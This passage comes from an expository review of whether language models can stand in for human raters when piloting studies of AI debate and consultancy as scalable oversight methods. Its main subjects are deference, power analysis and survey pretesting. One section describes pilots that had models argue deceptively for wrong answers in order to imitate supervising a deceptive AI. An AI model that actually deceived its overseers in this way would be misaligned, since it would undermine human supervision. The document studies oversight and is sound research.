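A model and a person can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. Rahman and colleagues reran each human session with a model judge in the person's place and counted how often the two gave the same verdict. After debate, GPT-4o agreed with the person 67.9 per cent of the time without a persona and 66.1 per cent with one. Two judges with accuracies of 70 and 77 per cent would agree about 61 per cent of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated, so judges with personas were only a little better than this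 baseline at predicting which claims a person would get wrong. Personas were more useful in consultancy, where they raised agreement from 52.2 to 64.7 per cent.

In this experiment, GPT-4o screened the claims, wrote the arguments on both sides and served as a judge. The screening seems to have worked: people were right 61 to 63 per cent of the time before hearing any arguments, which is a good starting point. But GPT-4o only checked the claims against written criteria, and the researchers made the final choice, so the result doesn't show that choosing the claims GPT-4o itself got wrong would have produced the same set.

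The human comparison is also imperfect, because the debate judges were a more practised and more select group than the consultancy judges. Everyone did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then invited 51 of the 68 to judge debates, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and reasoned clearly. The debate judges were 1.8 points more accurate before hearing any arguments, which would account for only a small part of the ten-point difference. In the final version of the paper, which adds climate claims, Rahman and colleagues put debate's advantage for people at 4 to 10 points, so the benefit varied even between two sets of factual claims.

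### Tasks that researchers chose to challenge models

Some debate research uses no human judges. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weaker models judge stronger ones on maths, coding, logic and problems with images. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks than in the experiments with hidden stories.

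*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of models on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles. One model proposed a solution, another criticised it, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Testing a model judge can't show whether a person would check those claims.

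*When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a study that used the hardest tasks the researchers could find with solutions that a program could check. The post lists several problem sets they rejected because their models already got nearly everything right. That makes sense for a study of model judges, but a team planning a human study couldn't use the same list. Problems that no longer challenge a model may still be hard for people, and the hardest programming problems may be impossible for most people to judge under any protocol.

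One of the rejected sets was HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, a collection of short programming problems. Researchers at New York University had earlier tried HumanEval on people who couldn't program and also found it too easy, but for a different reason.

### What non-programmers made of code

The NYU team wanted to know whether debate works when the AI is far more expert than the judge. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots, each with five judges who had no programming experience. The judges saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to pick the right output with the help of either two debaters or one consultant. Each pilot had ten debates and ten consultancies.

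In the first pilot, which used HumanEval problems and GPT-4 Turbo, the judges were right in eight of ten debates and all ten consultancies. After the team switched to much harder problems and Claude 3 Opus, the judges were again right in eight of ten debates, and in nine of ten consultancies.

With only ten sessions of each kind, these scores are little evidence that debate is worse than consultancy. The team concluded instead that the AI wasn't deceptive enough for the experiment, which was meant to imitate supervision of a highly capable and possibly deceptive AI. A consultant argues for the wrong answer about half the time, so if it could exploit its expertise, it should often have fooled the judges, but it almost never did. The team dropped the project in that form, but did not count the results as evidence against debate.

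The judges' explanations showed what had gone wrong. One had worked through the program step by step and found the answer without the AI. Another became suspicious because the consultant kept using words like "metaphorically" and "abstract" when pressed for evidence. Others noticed the AI contradicting itself. On the harder problems, the models arguing for the right answer also made more mistakes. Claude refused to help when the prompt suggested misleading the judge, so the team had to remove those instructions.

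A simulated pilot might also have produced ten correct answers out of ten, but the score would have been harder to interpret. The simulated judge might have seen through a weak argument, or it might have known how to program. Using people who couldn't program made the second explanation much less likely. The team considered an automated judge but thought it would be hard to get right, because it would have to simulate a smart person who knows nothing about programming, and a model good enough to judge well would probably know the answers.

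People in the pilots also barely used the search engine provided, and their searches were often poor. Some typed in the name of a single variable, not realising that it meant nothing outside the program. A simulated rater might write much better searches, which would make the tasks look easier than they are for people.

### When people defer to the AI

People were hard to fool in the NYU pilots, but *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) found that participants were easy to fool on questions in fields they knew little about. The researchers recruited 106 British freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave their own view, then saw GPT-4's answer, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. The researchers told them that GPT-4 was right most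 of the time but not always. Half also got a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

The guidance didn't help. Participants who received it got 73 per cent of the answers right, compared with 74 per cent for the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4's answers were right 75 per cent of the time, so someone who always agreed with GPT-4 would have done about as well as either group.

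People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong, so the research helped somewhat. But when many participants failed to find contrary evidence, they took that as confirmation. One wrote of having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Poor guidance was part of the problem. Experts judged that, when GPT-4 was wrong, only 39 per cent of the questions it suggested were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

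This kind of deference means that accuracy no longer reflects difficulty. If the AI is right 75 per cent of the time and people always agree with it, they score 75 per cent however hard the questions are. In ordinary consultancy, where the AI argues for a wrong answer half the time, the same people would score 50 per cent. A team that saw 75 per cent in a pilot might think it had found questions of medium difficulty, when it had only measured the AI's accuracy.

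The same habit may explain why, in an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people talking to a language model answered factual exam questions better than either the people or the model could alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that each further message a person sent was associated with slightly lower odds of a correct answer. They suggest that people often answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That would raise scores without anyone catching the model's mistakes, and it would stop working as oversight once the model knew more than the person about everything.

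A simulated rater that knows some law and surgery would need to defer less. It might spot GPT-4's mistakes, and the research guidance could then work well in a pilot because the rater already knew which leads to follow.

### Which human limits does a simulated rater lack?

In the study by Recchia and colleagues, each participant faced about 16 hours of research over several weeks, so a question's difficulty may have depended on how tired the participant was when they reached it. Simulated raters don't tire, so a pilot on them won't show this effect.

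Limited reading time is easier to imitate, because the researcher can withhold text. In one task used by Bowman and colleagues, people had five minutes to answer questions about a story too long to read in that time. A model can process the whole story at once, but giving it only part would make the task harder. Model judges scored at chance when Khan and colleagues hid the whole story from them, whereas telling models to act like weak students barely lowered their scores. But someone in a hurry skims, jumps ahead and rereads, so a researcher who cuts the text has to guess which parts that person would have missed.

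Some human weaknesses, such as deference and confirmation bias, also appear in models. Recchia and colleagues cite several studies that found confirmation bias in language models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, consultancy made model judges more likely to accept the proposed solution whether or not it was right. A simulated pilot may therefore show some deference, but its raters may defer on different questions than people do, or to a different degree.

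Rahman and colleagues found that even groups of people differed a lot in how often they abandoned a right answer. When judges began with the right answer and a consultant argued for the wrong one, those with mainstream views on COVID-19 gave up the right answer in about 60 per cent of sessions, and those with sceptical views in 39 per cent. To predict how hard a claim is to judge under consultancy, a simulated rater would have to reproduce both a person's first answer and how readily that person abandons it under pressure.

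## What happens to a power analysis built on simulated raters?

To work out how many people to recruit, a team needs to know how large the treatment effect will be and how widely the scores will scatter. It knows neither before the study, and a simulated pilot offers an estimate of both. When the team compares two equal groups and takes one judgement per person, the standard formula is

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / Δ²

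Here *n* is the number of people in each condition, Δ is the treatment effect, and σ is the standard deviation of the scores within a condition. The significance threshold determines *z*₁, which is 1.96 at the usual 5 per cent because chance alone puts an estimate more than 1.96 standard errors from zero 5 per cent of the time. The desired power determines *z*₂, which is 0.84 at 80 per cent because four in five estimates will clear the threshold if the true effect lies 0.84 standard errors beyond it. With these values, 2 × (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² is 15.7, which the rule of thumb rounds to 16.

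When each score is either right or wrong, the expected accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ determine the variance, so the team replaces 2σ² with *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂).

Now suppose the simulated standard deviation is *s* times the human one, and the simulated effect is *m* times the human one. Everything else in the formula cancels, which leaves

planned sample / needed sample = s² / m²

Because both errors are squared, even moderate ones greatly distort the power analysis. The table shows the effect on a study designed to have 80 per cent power.

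| Simulated spread, relative to human (*s*) | Simulated effect, relative to human (*m*) | Planned sample, relative to needed | Power with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.49 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.44 | 46% |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.22 | 26% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.39 | 6.6 | nearly 100% |

In the third row, the simulated raters vary somewhat too little and respond somewhat too strongly, so the team recruits only 22 per cent of the people it needs. In the fourth row, the errors in variation and response strength cancel, so the planned sample size is correct.

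The last row uses the headline study, in which GPT-4o mini recovered 39 per cent of the human effect. A team that planned from such a simulator would recruit 6.6 times as many people as it needed. Its result would be sound, but it would have wasted most of its budget. A team that couldn't afford that many people might never run the study.

Editing the prompt can change the planned sample size as much as changing the experiment can. When Suchecki and Florès removed three facts from each persona, the variance of GPT-5-mini's answers fell by about 30 per cent. If the effect stayed the same, that edit would reduce the planned sample size by the same proportion.

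The calculation also assumes that people show some effect. Hullman and colleagues report that in the large replication project by Cui and colleagues, simulated participants produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant with people, depending on the model. If the true effect is zero, no sample size is right, but the formula will still produce one from the simulated effect.

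### A sample of 16 instead of 129

Bisbee and colleagues ran the same power analysis on simulated and human data. The imagined study would test whether Americans had become more polarised since 2012, when party supporters rated their own party 47.4 points warmer than the other on a 100-point scale. In surveys from 2016 and 2020, the gap had grown by 7.8 points, with a standard deviation of 31.4. When ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo answered as the same respondents, the increase was 12.5 points, with a standard deviation of 16.1.

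To reach 80 per cent power, the study would need 129 people based on the human figures and 16 based on the simulated ones. With 16 people, it would have about a 15 per cent chance of detecting the real increase.

The narrow spread reduced the planned sample size more than the exaggerated effect did. The plan would have called for about 50 people if ChatGPT had exaggerated only the effect, and about 35 if it had understated only the spread.

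The model is out of date, and the test is simpler than a debate experiment because it compares one group with a fixed number. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) cites the result as a warning about sample-size planning. It advises researchers who study language models themselves to estimate variance from pilots on models rather than from human norms, and the same logic suggests that a study of people should estimate variance from human data.

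### What a plan based on model judges would have cost

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports accuracies that allow a similar calculation for debate. This is only an illustration, because Khan and colleagues didn't use their model judges to plan their human study.

A team that expected people to match the model judges, which were right 76 per cent of the time after debate and 54 per cent after consultancy, would calculate

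n = 7.85 × (0.76 × 0.24 + 0.54 × 0.46) / 0.22² ≈ 70

judgements per condition. People were actually right 88 and 78 per cent of the time, which calls for about 218. With 70, the study would have about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the ten-point benefit.

The model judges' scores were more spread out than people's here, because an accuracy of 54 per cent is close to a coin toss and gives nearly the largest variance that right-or-wrong scores can have. This wider spread partly protected the plan from too small a sample. With the human spread and the simulated effect, the team would have planned for only 45 judgements per condition. So the rule that simulated answers vary too little doesn't automatically apply to tasks with a correct answer.

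Running more simulated judges wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the pilot's confidence interval doesn't account for the model's bias. A careful team may plan for the low end of that interval instead of the best estimate. With 5,000 simulated judgements per condition, the interval around the 22-point benefit would run from about 20 to 24 points, and planning for the low end would raise the sample only from 70 to 83.

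Khan and colleagues collected far more data than this imaginary team would have. In the test phase of their human study, 21 judges received 47 questions each and gave 953 judgements across two forms of debate and two of consultancy, or about 238 per protocol if split evenly. Both comparisons between debate and consultancy were statistically significant, one with a p-value of 0.001 and the other only just, at 0.048.

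### When each rater judges many items

The figure of 218 counts independent judgements, so the team has to adjust it for differences between raters. If each rater works in only one condition and gives *k* judgements, the multiplier used earlier is

1 + (k − 1) × intraclass correlation

Suppose each rater judges 12 items. If the intraclass correlation among people is 0.2, the sample-size multiplier is 3.2, and the team needs about 698 judgements per condition, or 58 raters. Simulated raters that all run on one model may hardly differ. If their intraclass correlation is 0.02, the multiplier is 1.22, and the team would plan for only 22 raters per condition.

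This error compounds the earlier ones. A team that took every input to its power analysis from the simulation, including the 22-point benefit, would recruit eight raters per condition. Their 96 judgements would carry about as much information as 30 independent ones, and the study would have less than a 20 per cent chance of detecting the real benefit.

The wrong intraclass correlation can also lead the team to give each rater too many items. At a correlation of 0.02, doubling the session from 12 items to 24 gives the team 67 per cent more information from each rater, so longer sessions look worthwhile. At 0.2, doubling it gives only 14 per cent more, and a rater can never provide more information than five independent judgements would, however many items they judge. The team should then spend its money on more raters.

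Planners often leave this adjustment out. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), which compares the answers chatbots give when accessed in different ways, calculated that it needed 796 observations per condition to tell 50 per cent from 57 per cent. The calculation assumed independent observations, but the final analysis involved repeated measures. The paper calls the figure an approximate benchmark. The researchers collected at least 1,000 responses from each model in each condition, which left them some margin for error.

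In the vaccination trial in Ghana, people in the same village tended to make the same choice, and Batistoni and colleagues put the intraclass correlation at 0.65. With an average of about 13 participants per village, the multiplier is nearly nine. They combined the models' predictions with a small human sample drawn from 45 whole villages. Spreading the same number of people across all the available villages typically reduced the standard error by 39 per cent, as much as sampling 2.7 times as many people in whole villages would have. The models' predictions gave no detectable gain under either design.

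### If every rater sees both conditions

Stable differences between raters matter much less when each rater judges both debates and consultancies. A generally accurate rater does well in both, so their ability cancels out when the team compares the two. The multiplier becomes 1 minus the intraclass correlation. At a correlation of 0.2, the team needs about 174 judgements per condition instead of 698. That takes 29 raters who each judge six debates and six consultancies, compared with 116 raters (58 per condition) when each rater judges only one condition.

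The saving depends on debate helping everyone by about the same amount. Suppose the average benefit is ten points, but individual benefits have a standard deviation of 15, so debate helps some people a lot and misleads others. With 29 raters, power then falls from 80 to about 60 per cent. To plan for this, the team needs to know how differently people respond to debate. Personas that share a model may respond almost identically, and a simulated pilot would then make the smaller sample look adequate.

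Judging in one condition can also change how a person judges in the other. Someone who has watched two AIs expose each other's errors may become more suspicious of a lone consultant, which would shrink the measured benefit of debate. A simulated rater usually has no memory of earlier sessions, so a pilot can't show this effect unless the researchers put those sessions into the prompt.

### Why more raters can't replace more tasks

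Raters are only one source of uncertainty. Suppose the benefit of debate averages ten points across a large pool of tasks, with a standard deviation of 20 points between tasks, and the study uses 12 of them. Even with unlimited raters, the team wouldn't know whether it had happened to draw tasks on which debate works unusually well or badly. The standard error of the average can't fall below

20 / √12 ≈ 5.8 points

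An analysis that treats the tasks as a sample from the pool therefore has at most about 35 per cent power, no matter how many raters there are. Reaching 80 per cent power requires at least 34 tasks. With 47 tasks, the number in the test by Khan and colleagues, the maximum power would be about 92 per cent.

Adding raters is enough if the team only wants to make a claim about those 12 tasks. Otherwise it also needs enough tasks, and working out how many requires an estimate of how much debate's benefit to human raters varies from task to task. A simulator that wrongly predicts which tasks debate helps with will probably get this variation wrong too.

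### What an underpowered study leaves in the literature

With 70 judgements per condition, about 64 per cent of studies would fail to detect the ten-point benefit of debate. Readers may take a non-significant result as evidence that debate doesn't help people, though the study was too small to show that. Even a study that observed exactly the true ten-point benefit would have a confidence interval from about −2 to 22 points, so its result wouldn't be significant and wouldn't rule out the 22-point benefit that the model judges showed.

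The studies that find an effect exaggerate it, as in the sports science case. With 70 judgements per condition, a difference has to reach about 12.3 points to be significant, and the significant estimates of the benefit average about 16.6 points. At 80 per cent power, significant results would exaggerate the benefit by only about 12 per cent on average. In the earlier example, where power fell to 26 per cent, they would average nearly twice the true effect.

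The small samples chosen using the simulator can make it look more accurate than it is. If journals publish only the significant studies, the published human benefit will be around 17 points instead of ten, much closer to the simulated 22. Someone who then checks the simulator against the published literature will conclude that it exaggerates only slightly.

Low power also raises the share of significant findings that are false, as Hullman and colleagues point out in their discussion of pilots. Suppose researchers test 100 oversight methods, of which 20 help and 80 make no difference. At 80 per cent power, they detect 16 of the 20 useful methods, and about four of the other 80 also show a significant difference by chance, so one significant result in five is false. At 36 per cent power, they detect only about seven useful methods but still get about four false results, so more than a third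 of the significant results are false.

### Small human pilots mislead power analyses too

Statisticians have long warned against taking an effect size from a small human pilot, as Kraemer and colleagues did in 2006. Albers and Lakens showed in 2018 that power analyses based on pilot data can be biased. Batistoni and colleagues describe pilot estimates as "too noisy to guide even a power calculation".

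Suppose a team pilots its debate study on people and collects 20 judgements per condition. If people's true accuracies in the two conditions are 88 and 78 per cent, the standard error of the difference is nearly 12 points. About one such pilot in five would show no benefit or a loss of accuracy, and about one in seven would show a benefit at least as large as the 22 points found with model judges.

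The average over all such pilots would be correct, but teams don't follow up all of them. If a team goes ahead only when its pilot shows at least a ten-point benefit, the pilots that pass will show about 19 points on average. A sample planned from that average would be little more than a quarter of the size the study needs. With 80 judgements per condition in the pilot, the average would fall to about 15 points. Selecting human pilots this way turns their random error into the same kind of exaggeration that a simulator can produce without selection.

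The Swedish vaccination trial lets us compare a human pilot directly with simulations. The next table shows the sample size a team would have planned from each forecast of the payment's 4.7-point effect if it had known the correct variance.

| Source of the forecast | Forecast effect, in points | Planned sample, relative to needed |
|---|---|---|
| Human pilot | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o, as released | 4.2 | 1.3 |
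| Qwen3 32B, as released | 8.4 | 0.31 |
| OLMo 2 7B, as released | 0.2 | about 550 |
| Qwen3 8B, tuned on other studies | 20.0 | 0.06 |
| OLMo 2 32B, tuned on other studies | 45.1 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 32B, tuned on other studies | −5.0 | wrong direction |
| The four models tuned on the pilot | 1.6 to 2.8 | 2.8 to 8.6 |

The human pilot had 1,657 participants across six conditions, but it estimated only a little over half of the effect. That error would have wasted money by making the trial larger than necessary, whereas the two largest simulated forecasts would have left the trial with almost no chance of detecting the effect. GPT-4o gave the best forecast, but its training data may have included the published result. The 4.7-point effect is also uncertain, so the ratios are rough.

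In Ghana, the human pilot would have misled the team more seriously. It estimated the effect of the low cash incentive at 22.4 points, but the held-out figure was 13.3, so the team would have recruited about a third of the people it needed.

Pilots are more useful for the other inputs to the formula. Batistoni and colleagues accept that vaccination rates from a model tuned on a pilot help with power calculations, but add that the pilot already contains this information. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* assumed that persuasion by an AI would raise compliance by 10 per cent and persuasion by a person by 5 per cent. The researchers combined these assumptions with accuracy estimates from their pilot, generated 1,000 artificial data sets, and counted how often their preregistered analysis detected the difference.

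In this method, which is also called simulation, a computer draws random answers from accuracies and effects that the researchers have chosen and written down. No language model plays a participant. Readers can see where an assumed effect of 10 per cent came from, even if they disagree with it. The method also handles designs that the simple formula doesn't, such as those where the same people judge many of the same questions.

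### Proposals to plan sample sizes with language models

Some political scientists have proposed simulating respondents from representative survey data at the pilot stage to estimate sample size and power, and they support the idea with a replication study. A replication can show whether the method would have worked for studies with known results, but not how it performs when a team doesn't know the answer and has to choose its own settings.

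Hullman and colleagues suggest a more cautious use, in which a researcher could ask a model to generate some data sets that fit their expectations and others that challenge them, then see how the planned analysis performs on both. For a debate study, one data set might have every judge gaining 10 points, while another has a third of the judges gaining 30 and the rest nothing. The average benefit is the same in both, but the second would need more raters. The team would use the model to think of possibilities and wouldn't have to believe that any of them was a forecast. Hullman and colleagues present this as an opportunity and haven't tested whether it leads to better sample sizes.

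Prediction-powered inference has so far saved only a little human data. Broska and colleagues added 100,000 predicted decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, and the combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions. Researchers who cut their human sample by three quarters because of a simulation are assuming a far larger saving.

The most detailed proposal is *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, which Haobo Yang published in June 2026. Its formula for the number of simulated answers that would match a human study is, in full,

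simulated answers = human sample × λ / (1 − B/Δ)²

Here λ is the variance of the simulated answers divided by the variance of the human answers, and Δ is the smallest effect the team cares about. *B* is the size of the model's average error, plus an allowance for prompts that don't clearly convey the right condition. The human sample size in the formula comes from an ordinary power analysis, so a team can't use the method to decide how many people to recruit.

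Its rules for abandoning a simulator are more useful for a pilot. A team should abandon the simulator if its bias is at least as large as the effect of interest, if its answers vary more than ten times as much as people's, or if more than 5 per cent of prompts fail to convey the intended condition. Under the bias rule, a team would have rejected the model judges of Khan and colleagues as stand-ins for people. Those judges were 24 points less accurate than people after consultancy and 12 points less accurate after debate. Their average error was 18 points, while the effect under study was ten points.

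But the same rule would pass some bad simulators, because it averages errors across conditions and opposite errors cancel. Suppose people are right 88 per cent of the time after debate and 78 per cent after consultancy, while simulated raters are right 94 and 72 per cent. The average error is zero, yet the simulated benefit of debate is 22 points instead of ten. Yang also recommends checking the bias in each condition and testing whether the simulated and human effects are equivalent, which should catch the problem.

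No rule excludes a simulator whose answers vary too little. In the formula, low variance only reduces the number of simulated answers. That makes sense when estimating an average from those answers, but in a power analysis for a study of people, too little variance is one of the most damaging errors, as the comparison by Bisbee and colleagues showed.

Yang supports the method with proofs and worked examples but reports no new experiment. The examples use made-up inputs, and some of their human samples are too small. In one example, Yang states that 100 people per condition are enough to distinguish 72 per cent agreement from 78 per cent with 80 per cent power. If each person either agrees or disagrees, the standard formula gives about 814 people per condition, and 100 would provide only about 17 per cent power.

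The method also calls for at least 500 pairs of human and simulated answers to check the model, though two of its cost examples use 150 and 80. In a debate study with two conditions, 500 human answers would be 250 per condition. If the answers were independent, that would already be more than the 218 per condition needed to detect the ten-point benefit without simulation.

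## Can simulated raters find faults in instructions and questions?

A simulated pilot may still show that a question doesn't work, even if it badly misjudges an effect size. Hazra and colleagues tried their tool, UnexpectedParrots, on a survey about women's access to digital finance in Ethiopia. The survey asked whether respondents owned a phone, then asked everyone, including those who had said no, whether "that phone" had an active SIM card. One simulated participant, a 56-year-old in rural Ethiopia, reasoned that none of the options fitted and answered "No". In the data, women without phones would have looked the same as women whose phones had no active SIM card. The researcher running the survey recognised the problem at once because she had recently fixed similar ones during fieldwork.

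The simulated participant doesn't have to resemble any real Ethiopian woman here, because once a fault is pointed out, the researcher can confirm it by rereading the survey. If Hazra and colleagues are right that personas needn't be accurate for this purpose, a simulation could still improve a study even if it produces the wrong averages, shows too little spread and misrepresents what people find difficult.

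### A test against six paid participants

In UnexpectedParrots, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 plays 50 personas. It answers the survey one question at a time and writes out its reasoning before each answer. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the answers and reasoning, along with a list of common design faults. It then reports errors in the questions and lists topics the study should cover but doesn't. The researcher decides which criticisms to accept, and the tool rewrites the survey.

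Hazra and colleagues compared the tool with two alternatives on a survey about AI-generated misinformation that one of them was preparing. The survey had 42 questions, or 112 if each row of a grid counts separately. For one alternative, they paid six people $25 each to take the survey and criticise every question. For the other, they had Claude Opus 4.6 look for faults by reading the survey, with no simulated participants. Four authors, excluding the one who wrote the survey, then rated each criticism from 0 (wrong or irrelevant) to 3 (ignoring it could seriously compromise the results).

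| Source of the criticisms | Criticisms of existing questions | Average rating, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Six paid participants | 103 | 1.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without simulation | 34 | 2.31 |
| UnexpectedParrots | 82 | 2.44 |

Both AI methods received significantly higher ratings than the paid participants, but their ratings did not differ significantly from each other. A team could therefore get criticisms of nearly the same average quality by asking a good chatbot to find faults in the draft. Much of the benefit of a simulated pilot may come from a capable model reading the design, with the simulated participants adding little.

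The simulation in UnexpectedParrots raised 49 criticisms rated 2 or 3 that the model without simulation missed, and missed 11 that the other model raised. On the 14 questions that all three sources criticised, the simulation's criticisms also had significantly higher ratings than those from the other two. But its critic was a newer model than the one that only read the survey, so the simulated participants may not explain the difference. To find out, researchers would need to give the same model the same list of faults and the same number of attempts, with and without the personas' reasoning.

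The human pilot was a weak baseline because only two of the six participants gave any critical feedback. Asking people to criticise questions is also a poor way to find misunderstandings, because someone who has misread a question usually doesn't know it. The comparison covers a single survey, and the people who rated the criticisms had built the tool.

### What twelve researchers made of it

Hazra and colleagues also had 12 researchers try the tool on their own study designs, which ranged from surveys and interviews to a controlled experiment. Of the 11 who answered the closing questions, nine found it at least moderately useful, and seven said that many or most of its criticisms identified real problems. Some researchers had already interviewed or surveyed people, and the tool raised issues they had discovered that way.

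Researchers who distrusted the personas still valued the criticisms. One complained that the simulated Indians followed "a very 1980s archetype" but thought the criticisms were sound. Another considered the simulated participants fictitious and largely ignored what they wrote, but still rated the tool very useful. This supports the claim that the personas needn't be accurate, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the critic would have found many of the faults without them.

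### Can a model find faults just by reading?

In *Survey question evaluation at scale*, Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 check 118 draft survey questions written by students against a standard list of 27 possible problems. GPT-4 reviewed the questions directly, without simulating participants. It found 3.5 problems per question on average, while the students found 6.3 in their own questions and an expert found 12.1. GPT-4 caught only 22 per cent of the problems the expert had identified, and the students caught 37 per cent.

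The expert's list isn't a perfect standard, because experts often disagree about what counts as a problem. Models also differ in how many problems they catch. On a subset of 30 questions, Roberts and colleagues looked at problems that can bias answers, such as sensitive wording or demands on memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 62 per cent of those the expert had found, while GPT-4 caught 21 per cent.

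Simulation may still find faults that reading misses. *LLMs for survey pretesting* (2026) used 20 questions with deliberate flaws and seven from an established survey as controls. It compared a model reviewing the questions as an expert with a model simulating an interview about how a respondent understood them. The best version of the simulated interview found 75 per cent of the known problems and raised few false alarms. The two methods found different types of problem, so using both might help a team. But the results depended heavily on the prompt and the model, and a high score on deliberate flaws doesn't show that a model would find faults researchers haven't thought of.

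### Changes in meaning that models miss

A model's ratings may also fail to reflect a change in wording that matters to people. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) altered a few words in each of 30 short descriptions of moral or immoral behaviour so that the meaning changed. They randomly assigned 374 people to rate either the original or the reworded versions, from −4 for extremely unethical to +4 for extremely ethical. Four language models rated both versions.

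In one example, a person campaigns to release "wrongfully convicted prisoners". People gave this an average rating of 2.6, and GPT-4o-mini gave it 3.86. Changing "wrongfully" to "rightfully" lowered people's average to −1.35, but GPT-4o-mini's rating only fell to 3.81. In another example, someone cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him". Changing "shame" to "shave" raised people's average from −2.94 to 0.48, but GPT-4o-mini's rating only rose from −3.9 to −3.82.

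Across all 30 descriptions, the correlation between ratings of the two versions was 0.54 for people and 0.99 for GPT-4o-mini. The average rating changed by 2.20 points for people and 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini. Ratings from Llama-3.1-70B and Centaur, the model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, changed by about 1.2 points. On the original descriptions, all four models' ratings had correlated almost perfectly with people's, so checking the models only on the familiar wording would not have revealed the problem.

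If a team tried two wordings of a rating question on such a model, it would see little difference in the answers and might treat the wordings as interchangeable. But these models are old, and newer ones may respond differently to such changes. Some of the reworded descriptions were also deliberately absurd, such as closing an elevator door on "an elderly mosquito", and a real study is unlikely to contain anything similar. Schröder and colleagues oppose replacing participants with models but think models may be useful for pilot testing and refining materials.

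Changes that people would ignore can also affect a model's answers. Cummins cites research by Lutz and colleagues in which minor changes to a prompt's formatting dramatically changed simulated answers. So when two wordings produce different simulated results, the cause may be the prompt's layout or the researcher's choice of model and settings, rather than how people would read the question.

### An instruction that only people misread

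The most worrying faults for a simulated pilot are those that depend on raters being inattentive or ignorant. UnexpectedParrots tells its personas to consider how they read each question, weigh every option and explain their hesitations, and they write a median of 430 words of reasoning per question. Reasoning at this length helps them notice when no option fits, but hardly anyone taking a paid online survey reads so carefully.

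Simulated participants also tend to know too much. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 answered as residents of the Baltimore area. It predicted that 4 per cent would know nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, but the real figure was 56 per cent. A simulated rater may likewise understand a technical term in the instructions that would confuse many real raters.

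Suppose raters compare two AI answers, one with a factual error. The instructions tell them, at the end of a long paragraph, to select the answer *with the error*. All 50 simulated raters do so, but a fifth of the human raters skim the paragraph, assume they should pick the better answer, and select the correct one.

Raters who follow the instruction find the error 80 per cent of the time after a debate and 70 per cent after consultancy. Those who misread it are just as good at telling the answers apart but click on the opposite one, so the team scores them as right only 20 and 30 per cent of the time. The measured accuracies are

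debate: 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68 per cent

consultancy: 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62 per cent

The benefit of debate has shrunk from ten points to six. With 290 independent judgements per condition, the team would have had 80 per cent power to detect the ten-point benefit, but it would have about 33 per cent power to detect the six-point one.

The problem is worse if raters who have just read a long debate are more likely to skim the instruction. If 30 per cent misread it after a debate and 10 per cent after consultancy, measured accuracy is 62 per cent for debate and 66 per cent for consultancy, so debate appears to do harm. Random assignment can't prevent this, because the raters' clicks no longer measure what the team thinks they measure.

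A model might spot this fault when asked to criticise the instructions, even if it would never make the mistake as a rater. In the study by Roberts and colleagues, GPT-4 reported only 5 per cent of the possible problems with instructions, while the expert reported 29 per cent. On the subset of 30 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 20 per cent, close to the average of 23 per cent for three experts. Asking a recent model where a hurried person might go wrong may therefore work better than asking it to imitate one.

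### False alarms and missed faults

When a simulated pilot reports a fault that isn't there, the team loses some time. The 12 researchers who tried UnexpectedParrots received 521 criticisms, about 43 each, and lowered the tool's severity ratings four times as often as they raised them. Five said they spent more time than they would have reviewing the study alone, and four said they spent less.

Rewriting a question because of a false alarm wastes time and may change what the question measures. Adding questions also makes a survey longer, and one researcher rejected suggestions she considered useful because her respondents would get tired.

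A missed fault usually does more harm than a false alarm because it reaches the experiment. The team may find it only after spending the budget, or never find it and publish a wrong result. A specific criticism from a simulated pilot is therefore worth checking, but a lack of criticism is poor evidence that people will understand the study.

### What think-aloud interviews add

During a think-aloud interview, the researcher can ask follow-up questions such as "What did you take 'error' to mean?", which can expose a misunderstanding that the participant hasn't noticed. In the example, someone might say, "This answer is better, so I'll click it," and the team would know what to fix. Hinck, King and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Evidence that Respondents Understand Your Survey Questions?*, say that detailed conversations with respondents are widely recognised as the best way to test understanding,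 but that researchers rarely use them because they take so long.

Small numbers limit what interviews can find. If a fault affects a share *p* of people, the chance that at least one of *n* participants shows it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

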